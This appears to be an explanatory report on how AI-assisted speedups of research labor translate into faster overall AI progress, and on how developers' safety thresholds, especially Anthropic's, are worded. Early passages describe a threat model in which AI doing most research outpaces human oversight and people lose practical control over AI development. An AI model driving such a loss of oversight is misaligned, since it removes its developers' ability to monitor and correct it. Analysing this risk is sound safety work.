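# Research labor speedup and overall AI progress speedup as safety thresholds

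## What a speedup of AI research can mean

AI companies use their AI systems to help build the next ones, and several have promised stronger safeguards once this help speeds up AI research by a certain amount. That speedup can mean that researchers get through their work faster (a labor speedup) or that AI systems improve faster (a progress speedup). Because progress also depends on how much computing power a company has, a large labor speedup can produce a small progress speedup. A safety rule tied to labor speedup can therefore take effect years before one tied to progress speedup.

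These promises appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer describes how it will test its models for severe risks and what protections it will add. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a governance research institute, the frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Nine of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rely on capability thresholds, which are levels at which a specific ability would pose a severe risk and call for new protections. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many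 well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That put Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, where OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

METR gives the usual reason for listing faster AI research alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons: if AI automates much of AI research, capabilities, including dangerous ones, could grow or spread faster than anyone can oversee them. OpenAI has described a further danger, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. As AI does more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct it, and may lose practical control over how AI develops. This second danger could arise without the first if a company handed most of its research to AI while a shortage of chips kept progress at its old pace.

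### From a faster task to faster progress

Three inputs to AI progress matter most here. Research labor is the work of thinking up improvements, building them and judging whether they help. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test those ideas, often by training small models with and without a change. Training compute is the computing power used to train the final model. A company draws both kinds of compute from the same limited stock of chips it uses to serve customers.

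An example with invented numbers shows how the inputs combine. A team wants to find out whether a new way of filtering training data makes models better. Without AI, the team spends ten working days writing the code, fifteen days waiting for the trial runs, and five days reading the results and deciding what to do, for a total of thirty days. Coding agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step programming jobs, cut the ten days of coding to two.

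Coding goes five times as fast, which is the task speedup. The people's part of the project falls from fifteen days to seven. To match that without AI, they would have to work about 2.1 times as fast, which is the labor speedup. The trial runs still take fifteen days, so the whole project takes twenty-two days instead of thirty. If the company's methods improve in proportion to how fast it finishes such projects, the algorithmic progress speedup is about 1.4. If half of the improvement from one model to the next comes from better methods and half from more training compute, the overall progress speedup is only about 1.2.

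A real team would prepare a second idea during the fifteen days the first one runs, and faster coding would let it prepare more. But those ideas also need chips, and they have to wait when all the chips are busy. Faster researchers can partly get around this limit by choosing better experiments or catching bugs before a long run starts. Much of the disagreement is over how much this helps.

The speedup shrinks from 5 to 1.2 in steps, each with a different cause. A researcher's speedup is smaller than the speedup on a single task because AI speeds up the rest of the job less. Researchers at OpenAI can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), but agents are much less useful on other tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents succeeded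 on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used that figure to estimate the labor speedup, which he calls researcher uplift. He began by noting that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, since coding is only part of the job.

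When researchers work faster, research speeds up by a smaller factor because experiment compute is limited. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research starts with a simple case. If a company's staff worked X times as fast and its experiment compute also grew by a factor of X, research would go X times as fast at that moment, leaving aside that good ideas get harder to find. A labor speedup makes the staff faster but doesn't add compute. OpenAI has also acknowledged that compute could constrain research more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

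"Algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for what speeds up at this step. Most of it might be better training data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and much of the measured gain might come from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. Researchers would learn less about these innovations from small experiments, which would make a shortage of compute harder to work around.

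The last step is from algorithmic progress to overall progress, which also depends on training compute. Researchers often combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method needs half the computation to train an equally good model, efficiency has doubled. If the company also trains its next model with three times the computation, effective compute has grown sixfold. Faster researchers can achieve the next doubling of efficiency sooner, but they do little to speed up the growth in training compute, because new chips and data centers take time to build. Even AI that helped design better chips would take longer to have an effect. Greenblatt roughly estimates that a fourfold labor speedup would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

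OpenAI's figures suggest that the work done by AI agents can increase far more than the rate of AI progress. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the work of OpenAI's coding agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, where an agent workday is eight hours of continuous running. On an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results into one score, OpenAI estimated that frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate, for the period since late 2024, was 14 points a year. The two rates cover different periods and may not be comparable, so the difference between them can't be credited to AI assistance. Even so, they differ by only about a sixth, while agent activity rose about elevenfold.

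### What "productivity" can stand for

Claims about AI in research often come as a single number for "productivity". Anthropic published one such number, a fourfold gain, without making clear what it measured. In response, Greenblatt separated four things it could have meant.

He calls the first of them serial labor acceleration, which is another name for the labor speedup. It is how many times as fast everyone at the company would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as productive without AI as it is now with AI. Greenblatt's earlier *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* specifies that the company gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to work the AI into its routines, and that it may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries.

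It isn't entirely clear which AI work the definition covers. A reader of that earlier post pointed out that companies train reasoning models partly on data that other AI models generate or grade. Perhaps no amount of faster human work could replace that, in which case even a fairly old model might already count as providing an enormous labor speedup. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do, or would typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise.

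Parallel labor acceleration is the number by which the company would have to multiply its staff to be as productive without AI as it is now with it. This assumes that the new staff would have the same mix of skills as the current staff and know the company equally well.

Having ten times as many staff is less valuable than having staff who work ten times as fast. A researcher working at ten times normal speed can do the work of ten people by doing their jobs one after another, without having to brief nine colleagues. Ten people at normal speed cannot always match her, because when each experiment's result suggests the next hypothesis, most of them have nothing useful to do until the current step is finished. Under the definition, they also bring no new kinds of skill. For the same reason, Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* treats the number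 of researchers and the amount of working time as separate quantities when comparing imaginary AI companies.

The distinction affects how to read reports about AI agents, because running many agents at once is more like hiring people than like making them think faster. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organization logged 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) cautioned that this ratio measures the work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the staff had, in effect, roughly quadrupled.

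A survey question in OpenAI's later report comes closer to Greenblatt's thought experiment. OpenAI asked research staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without them, a parallel labor acceleration of about 1.7. The labor speedup would be lower, because the same benefit requires a smaller increase in speed than in headcount. The number has a clear meaning, but it deserves little weight because employees were guessing about a hypothetical trade.

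Greenblatt's third notion, current work acceleration, is the factor by which last week's work would have taken longer without AI. It can be far higher than the labor speedup, because people do different work once AI makes some tasks faster. Kwa reports that colleagues at METR generate plenty of code they would never write by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between the tasks in a project. If an agent takes one hour to build a tool that would have taken a person twenty, the current work acceleration on that tool is twenty. But the benefit to research is only the tool's value, which may be less than that of an hour of the researcher's ordinary work. For that reason, a reader commenting on the Redwood Research post called this measure relatively useless, along with the remaining one, the fraction of work done by AI.

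AI doing 90% of the work does not imply that people get ten times as much done. Suppose a researcher's forty-hour week includes twenty hours of coding, and AI comes to write 90% of the lines. She still spends two hours writing the last tenth by hand, and eight hours explaining tasks to the agents and checking their output. Her other twenty hours of work are unchanged, so the same week's work now takes thirty hours, a speedup of a third. A tenfold speedup would require fitting all of it, including meetings, into four hours. It is also unclear how to count the eight hours of explaining and checking, which are human work on lines credited to AI. Greenblatt finds it hard to turn any such percentage into a labor speedup.

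Developers' thresholds differ in whether they concern research labor or overall AI progress. METR quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns labor and compares a model's effect to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic (2026) has also specified that its threshold refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

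For the team with the data filter, whether a safety threshold takes effect depends on whether it measures labor speedup or overall progress. A threshold at a twofold labor speedup has already taken effect, while overall progress is up by about a fifth. If the trial runs could never take less than fifteen days, a threshold at twofold overall progress would never take effect. Even if the human work took no time, the company would finish projects only twice as fast, and overall progress would reach 1.5 times its old pace. The company might then be right to carry on as before, since its models would not be arriving much sooner. But it might also have missed the point at which AI took over most of the research.

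## How a labor speedup converts into a progress speedup

The team with the data filter had a single project, so counting days was enough to find its speedup. This doesn't work for a company, because it runs many overlapping projects. To convert a company's labor speedup into a progress speedup, researchers use a production function, a formula from economics that gives the output of a process from the amounts of its inputs. The inputs here are research labor and experiment compute, and the output is the rate at which algorithms improve.

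Two such formulas are in common use. They give nearly the same result when AI helps researchers modestly, but very different results when it helps them a lot.

### From labor to algorithms

Economists call the simpler formula Cobb-Douglas. Applied to AI research, it reads:

algorithmic progress speedup = L^a × C^(1−a)

L is the labor speedup, and C is the factor by which experiment compute has grown, so C equals 1 if the company has the same chips as before. The labor exponent, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labor matters relative to compute. If L and C both double, the rate of progress doubles too, whatever the value of a.

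The exponent a is what economists call an elasticity, meaning that 1% more labor, with compute unchanged, makes algorithmic progress about a% faster. For large changes, the effect compounds. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sets a at 0.55, so each doubling of labor multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. A fourfold labor speedup is two doublings, which multiplies the rate by about 2.14. Greenblatt rounds this to 2.15.

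Under this formula, labor can always make up for missing compute. If a company lost half of its experiment chips, its researchers would have to work about 1.8 times as fast to keep progress at the same pace (own calculation).

The exponent is a judgment, and nobody has measured it well. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold labor speedup would make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3 and 2.6 times as fast with 0.7 (own calculations). He offers the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

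Company budgets offer a rough check on labor's elasticity, *a*. A company that wants the most research for its money shifts spending toward whichever input adds more research per dollar, until both add the same amount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Taken at face value, that puts *a* near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. But the cost of training particular models isn't the same as a company's research budget, and if a company can't buy all the chips it wants, its spending shares may not match the elasticities.

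The discussion so far has held C at 1, but experiment compute is growing quickly, which speeds up research whether or not AI helps. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which by itself would multiply research input by about 1.6 each year under Greenblatt's exponents. Kwa also considers a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while its labor speedup reaches about 3.5. Its algorithmic research would go 5.1 times as fast as before, but only a factor of two would come from AI. A threshold at twofold algorithmic progress that counted only AI's contribution would just be taking effect.

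AI assistance also uses compute that could otherwise run experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI replaces human research labor, leaves the division of compute between these uses to future work. The amount that agents use may no longer be trivial. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months (noted by Cunningham and colleagues). If agents took a fifth of the chips that a company had used for experiments, C would fall to 0.8, and a fourfold labor speedup would make algorithmic progress 1.94 times as fast instead of 2.14 times (own calculation).

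### From algorithms to overall progress

The next step adds training compute. A doubling of training compute raises effective compute as much as a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does. Suppose that in a normal year a company gets two doublings from better algorithms and one from larger training runs. Effective compute then doubles three times, and two-thirds of the progress comes from algorithms.

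That is the split Greenblatt assumes. With a fourfold labor speedup, algorithms deliver about 4.3 doublings a year instead of two. Training compute still delivers one. The total rises from 3 to about 5.3 doublings, which is roughly 1.75 times the old pace. In general:

overall progress speedup = w × (algorithmic progress speedup) + (1 − w)

Here w is the share of progress that came from algorithms before AI sped anything up.

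For overall progress to go twice as fast, the company needs six doublings a year. Training compute supplies one of them, so algorithms have to supply five instead of two, and algorithmic progress must go 2.5 times as fast. With a = 0.55, that takes a labor speedup of about 5.3.

The table shows the labor speedup that each meaning of "2x" requires if experiment compute is unchanged. The 5.3 figure is from Greenblatt and the 3.5 is from Kwa. The other conversions are this report's calculations from the same formulas.

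| What doubles | Labor speedup needed if a = 0.7 | If a = 0.55 | If a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Algorithmic progress | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Overall progress, with 2/3 from algorithms | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |
| Overall progress, with 1/2 from algorithms | 4.8 | 7.4 | 39 |

Some apparent disagreements arise only because people mean different rows. Kwa expects a company to double its research speed at a labor speedup of about 3.5, while Greenblatt says 5.3. Kwa used Greenblatt's exponent but counted only algorithmic progress. Other differences are real. Greenblatt reads a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring a labor speedup of about 8 to double the pace of overall progress, and Anthropic has suggested a far higher figure.

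The exponent, a, matters more than anything else in the table. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires a labor speedup of 3.7 if a is 0.7, but 21 if a is 0.3, because with a smaller exponent each further gain in progress requires a much larger gain in labor. A company certain that its labor speedup was 4 would still not know whether it had crossed a 2x overall threshold, since its overall progress would be 2.1 times as fast as before if a were 0.7 and 1.3 times as fast if a were 0.3 (own calculations).

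The weight w is easier to check because it depends on two growth rates that people have tried to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms would account for 42% to 60% of the growth in effective compute. Doubling overall progress would then require a labor speedup of about 9 at the 42% share and about 6 at the 60% share (own calculations).

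Greenblatt's estimate of two-thirds is above that range. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about twentyfold a year to account for two-thirds of progress. His estimate is easier to defend if training compute has grown more slowly recently. If it now grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 3.3-fold a year, an elevenfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency a year would be enough. Data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so it's hard to say whether its growth has slowed that much.

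Greenblatt has revised these constants. His earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, gave algorithms two-fifths of the weight. It also used a cruder adjustment for scarce compute, which cut the gain from a threefold labor speedup by about a quarter. That made overall progress 1.6 times as fast. His newer constants give 1.55 for the same labor speedup (own calculation), but the results are close partly by coincidence, because he raised both the weight on algorithms and the penalty for scarce compute, which have opposite effects. At a tenfold labor speedup, the old version gives 3.2 and the new one gives 2.7.

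The weight also depends on the baseline for measuring the speedup. If chip supplies ran short and training compute stopped growing, all remaining progress would come from algorithms. A labor speedup of 3.5 would then double the rate of overall progress compared with what the company could manage without AI. Compared with the company's own past rate, when training compute was still growing, progress would be only a third faster (own calculation with Greenblatt's constants). The same company could therefore cross a threshold based on AI's contribution without crossing one based on historical rates.

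### When more labor stops helping

Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labor can make progress arbitrarily fast, so a company with one chip and a billion brilliant researchers would progress very quickly. Many people doubt this, and the second formula allows for the possibility that the shortage of chips would hold the company back.

Economists call it the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. In the version that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI companies, it reads, with the letters used above:

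algorithmic progress speedup = (s × L^ρ + (1 − s) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At the starting point, the share s works as a did before, so 1% more labor makes algorithmic progress s% faster. The new quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

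Take equal shares and a σ of 0.5. With compute fixed, the formula shrinks to 2L/(L + 1), and own calculations give these results:

| Labor speedup | Algorithmic progress speedup | Overall progress speedup, with 2/3 from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.55 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1.67 |

Speeding up research labor alone can raise overall progress to at most 1.67 times its old pace, so it would never trigger a safety threshold set at twice the old pace.

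Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If half of a program's running time goes to steps that can't be made faster, speeding up the other half can at most double the program's speed. Making that half L times as fast makes the whole program 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L) times as fast, which equals 2L/(L + 1). The same formula applies exactly to the data-filter team, which spent half of its thirty days on trial runs.

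In that example, the chips sat idle while people wrote code and read results, so the gain came from faster work reducing the idle time. A team that already kept its chips busy around the clock would gain nothing by working faster, unless it also chose better experiments. This is the case where σ equals 0, which is a more pessimistic assumption than Amdahl's law.

A similar ceiling can apply inside the researcher's own job. Kwa considers a case where coding takes half of a researcher's time and research needs code and other work in fixed proportion. Even instant coding could then only double the researcher's output. He rejects this extreme because Anthropic's code output has grown eightfold, while fixed proportions would have allowed it to double at most. If both ceilings applied, instant coding would give a labor speedup of 2, an algorithmic progress speedup of 1.33 and an overall progress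 speedup of 1.22 (own calculation).

The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies rapid AI progress, tabulates the maximum speed of algorithmic progress for several values of the substitution parameter, again assuming equal shares and fixed compute. The next table restates some of these results in terms of σ and adds this report's calculations for overall progress, assuming two-thirds of it comes from algorithms.

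| σ | Highest possible algorithmic progress speedup | Highest possible overall progress speedup | Labor speedup needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | No amount is enough |
| 0.67 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 22 | 7.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | No limit | 6.3 |

With these shares and weights, no labor speedup is large enough to reach a 2x overall threshold when σ is below about 0.57. When σ is a little above that, reaching the threshold requires an enormous labor speedup. By 0.83, the ceiling is so high that it hardly affects the threshold. Economists' estimates for other industries cover most of this range. Whitfill and Wu obtained one estimate for AI companies far above 1 and another near 0. Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas.

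It would be hard to tell which formula is right by observing small speedups. At a labor speedup of 1.5, algorithmic progress goes 1.22 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas with equal shares and 1.20 times as fast under the CES formula with a σ of 0.5. No one can measure algorithmic progress finely enough to tell these apart. The difference becomes clear only once labor has sped up much more. At a labor speedup of 10, the predictions are 3.2 and 1.8 (own calculations).

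The labor exponent is constant under Cobb-Douglas but falls as labor speeds up under the CES formula with a σ of 0.5. It starts at 0.5, drops to 0.2 at a fourfold labor speedup and reaches 0.09 at a tenfold one (own calculation). Greenblatt makes a similar point in the comments on his *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He compares the effect of scarce compute to tax brackets, with the first doubling of labor losing less to the shortage than the fourth.

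The ceiling also depends on how much compute the company has for experiments. If that compute triples while the staff stays the same size, labor becomes the scarcer input, so AI labor helps more. With a σ of 0.5, unlimited labor could then make algorithmic progress four times as fast as without AI, instead of twice as fast, and overall progress three times as fast (own calculation). As compute grows, a progress threshold that no labor speedup could reach one year might therefore become reachable the next.

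In practice the balance has moved less than that, because Cunningham and colleagues' estimates show staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year, not much slower than the supply of chips. More chips also may not mean more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu try another version of the model that replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. If those runs grow as fast as the chip supply, that number stays constant, and so does the ceiling.

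### What the formulas leave out

Greenblatt's 2.15 is the speed of algorithmic progress at the moment the labor speedup arrives. He sets aside diminishing returns, the tendency for good ideas to become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the effect of a one-time gain in labor wears off.

How quickly the boost to progress wears off depends on growth rates that are only roughly known. As a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. If this continues and AI adds a one-time, permanent labor speedup of 4, algorithmic progress jumps to 2.14 times its old pace. On a simple model in which researchers don't get in each other's way, it falls to 1.45 times the old pace after six months and 1.22 times after a year, and eventually returns to the old pace.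 The company stays about eight months ahead of where it would have been (own calculations). To keep algorithmic progress at double its old pace indefinitely, the labor speedup would have to grow about sevenfold every year.

This matters for any threshold that requires a sustained speedup. A company could pass 2x on Greenblatt's formula in March and fall back below it by summer, even if its researchers were still working just as fast.

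The labor speedup will probably grow, because faster progress produces better AI, which speeds up researchers further. The size of the speedup today does not determine whether this loop outruns diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough figure for recent models is 9%, based on self-reports that they think are too high, though they expect the return to be increasing. For the later stage when AI does all the research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates under which progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else held it back.

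Delays are missing too. Chan and colleagues report that training a large model can take three months or more, and a better algorithm does not help a model that is already most of the way through training. A company whose researchers suddenly doubled their rate of discovery would see little change in its finished models for a while. It could reduce the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by using efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can help.

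The weighted sum has a weakness of its own, because it assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, so that doublings from algorithms and from training compute can be added together. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster in large training runs than in small ones. They also describe an extreme case in which new algorithms improve a model only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, faster researchers would develop ideas that their company had too few chips to use. Algorithmic progress would appear fast, but overall progress would not speed up until training compute caught up.

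These omissions all make the formulas overestimate progress, at least until the feedback loop grows strong, but Forethought stresses one that makes them underestimate it. Researchers use compute to get experimental results, and AI can get more results from the same chips by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and learning from smaller ones. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought acknowledges the possible objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that the compute these need doesn't fall relative to the chips available. It responds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for a decade, without an evident slowdown in algorithmic progress.

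Learning twice as much from each chip is the same as setting C to 2 in the formulas. Combined with a fourfold labor speedup, that would make overall progress 2.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's constants and 2.1 times as fast under the CES formula with a σ of 0.5. The CES result is above the limit of 1.67 that held when only labor improved (own calculations).

AI that saves compute as well as time also complicates the definition of the labor speedup, which compares people using AI with faster people who have none. The people without AI would have to work faster still to make up for the compute that AI would have saved. Under Greenblatt's constants, the labor speedup in this example would be about 7, not 4. Under the CES formula, no speed would be enough, so the labor speedup would be infinite. An estimate based on how much time AI saves researchers would still be 4.

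## The case for a threshold on overall progress

The labor speedup becomes hard to define when AI saves compute as well as time. A threshold on overall progress avoids this problem because nobody has to imagine how fast people would need to work without AI. The company compares how much its models improved in a year with how much they would normally improve. If AI designs better experiments, or produces training data that no amount of human work could replace, that help counts once it improves the models.

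The main argument for a threshold on overall progress is that faster progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous abilities. Before a model gains such an ability, its developer needs tests that would detect it and safeguards against its misuse, and governments may need new rules. This work takes months or years. If models improve twice as fast, there is half as much time to do it, but if researchers work twice as fast and a shortage of chips keeps models improving at the old pace, the time available stays the same. On this view, a labor speedup is dangerous only to the extent that it makes models improve faster, so a safety threshold should be based on how fast they improve.

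Anthropic gave a similar reason when it added a threshold for AI research to its framework in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company worried that AI able to advance AI development could bring rapid and unpredictable gains, which might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks.

Under the testing rules in the same document, faster progress could leave little time between full tests. Anthropic had to test a new model fully once it had four times the effective compute of the last fully tested one, or once six months of smaller improvements had accumulated. The company estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so a fourfold gain took 4.7 months. At double the pace, it would take 2.3 months (own calculations). Anthropic had already dropped a three-month testing schedule because it led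 teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), lists other safeguards that fast progress could undermine. Staff would have less time to explore what a new model can do, so they would be more likely to miss a risk nobody had thought to test for. Whistleblowers might not have time to speak up if a company ignored its own rules.

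A false alarm could also trigger burdensome safety measures. The plan for this threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes ambitious security research and logging and analyzing all critical AI development work. If the company had a clear lead over its competitors, it would also delay development until it could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk. If lost preparation time were the only danger, a company would gain little by taking these measures when its researchers had become faster but its models arrived no sooner than before.

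### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic combined two capabilities in one threshold in version 2.0 and separated them in version 2.1. The lower level was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher level was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning faster growth in effective compute.

Under Anthropic's definition, the higher level would be reached if, in one year, the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic calculated average yearly growth by multiplying three growth factors: 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency, and 3 for post-training enhancements, which are improvements made after the main training run. The product is about 35, so two average years multiply effective compute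 by about 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

The last of the three rates was an informal estimate, and the threshold was sensitive to it. If post-training enhancements had contributed a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, two average years would have multiplied effective compute by about 550 (own calculation). The numerical test also applied regardless of why growth had sped up, so taken literally, it could have counted a year in which a rival company simply bought far more chips.

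Anthropic dropped these numbers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which applied the threshold to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Under Greenblatt's constants, the first reading requires a labor speedup of 5.3 rather than 2.

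In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first reading, and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is that models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This route depends on what AI can do, so a company could reach it even if the pace of progress did not change.

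The other route is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect aggregate capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or chips, so that the trend could lead to still greater acceleration. This changes the baseline from a historical average to an estimate of progress without significant AI help.

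That change raised a new question, which the arithmetic in the next part makes easier to see.

### Why doubled progress means 81x

A footnote in version 3.1 explains what Anthropic means by doubling the rate of progress. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting those two years into one, so effective compute has to grow 81-fold in a year. An 18-fold gain, twice the normal ninefold, would equal only about 1.3 years of normal progress (own calculation).

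If training compute still grows threefold that year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, so an overall progress speedup of 2 requires an algorithmic progress speedup of 3.

In the same footnote, Anthropic explains that it does not treat doubled productivity as doubled progress because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, a labor speedup of 2 in the footnote's example would raise the yearly gain in effective compute from 9x to about 15x, and doubling headcount instead of everyone's speed would raise it less. Even a labor speedup of 4, which is one way to read the productivity gain Anthropic has reported, would raise it to only about 32x. Doubling the rate of progress, which means a yearly gain of 81x, would take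 a labor speedup of about 7.4 (own calculations).

The example also shows that the new baseline was unsettled. If a chip shortage stopped the growth in training compute, effective compute would grow only threefold a year without AI. If AI then doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, effective compute would again grow ninefold a year. On a log scale, that is double the rate without AI, but it is no faster than before the shortage. Under version 3.1, a company in this position could have reached the threshold.

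This part of the policy stayed the same in versions 3.2 and 3.3 but changed in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The threshold now requires progress to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The company with the chip shortage no longer meets the threshold. To do so, it would have to reach 81x, the same as before the shortage, with all of the gain coming from algorithms.

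In the changelog, Anthropic explains that steady or slowing progress would be a reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate, as long as other factors kept offsetting the help from AI. This follows from the view that speed is the danger, but the offsetting factors may not last. If the company in the example got its chips back and training compute again grew threefold a year, effective compute would grow 27-fold a year, or one and a half times the old pace, without any further improvement in its AI. That is still below the threshold, but people outside the company would have had little warning.

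Google DeepMind's threshold, in the wording that METR quoted in 2025, also compares progress with historical rates, so a company that used AI only to keep up its old pace would not meet it. But the wording doesn't specify a multiple, so two people who agreed that progress was 1.5 times as fast could disagree about whether it had accelerated "substantially". Anthropic's threshold avoids that disagreement by specifying a factor of 2, but it doesn't settle how to measure the factor.

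### Measuring only software

Davidson's proposal also measures progress, but it leaves out training compute. He sets the dangerous level at the point where AI makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. Software includes training algorithms, prompting, fine-tuning and the tools built around a model. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every twelve months, at the dangerous level it would halve every four.

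He leaves training compute out because its growth has built-in limits. A company has to wait for new chips or raise the money to buy them, and its rivals can roughly observe how many it has, so they can rule out that it is racing ahead. Very fast progress from software alone would remove both protections, and outsiders would find it hard to measure or control. He would therefore watch the part of progress that AI could speed up most suddenly, even though chips also affect capabilities.

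Forethought gives several reasons for setting the level at 3x. Davidson thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks to reach that level. In his example, better training algorithms alone would increase effective compute eightfold in a year, which he compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without more training compute. Progress would also start from a far more capable model than GPT-3.5, and it might soon speed up further. These are rough judgments, and Forethought labels the note a draft for discussion.

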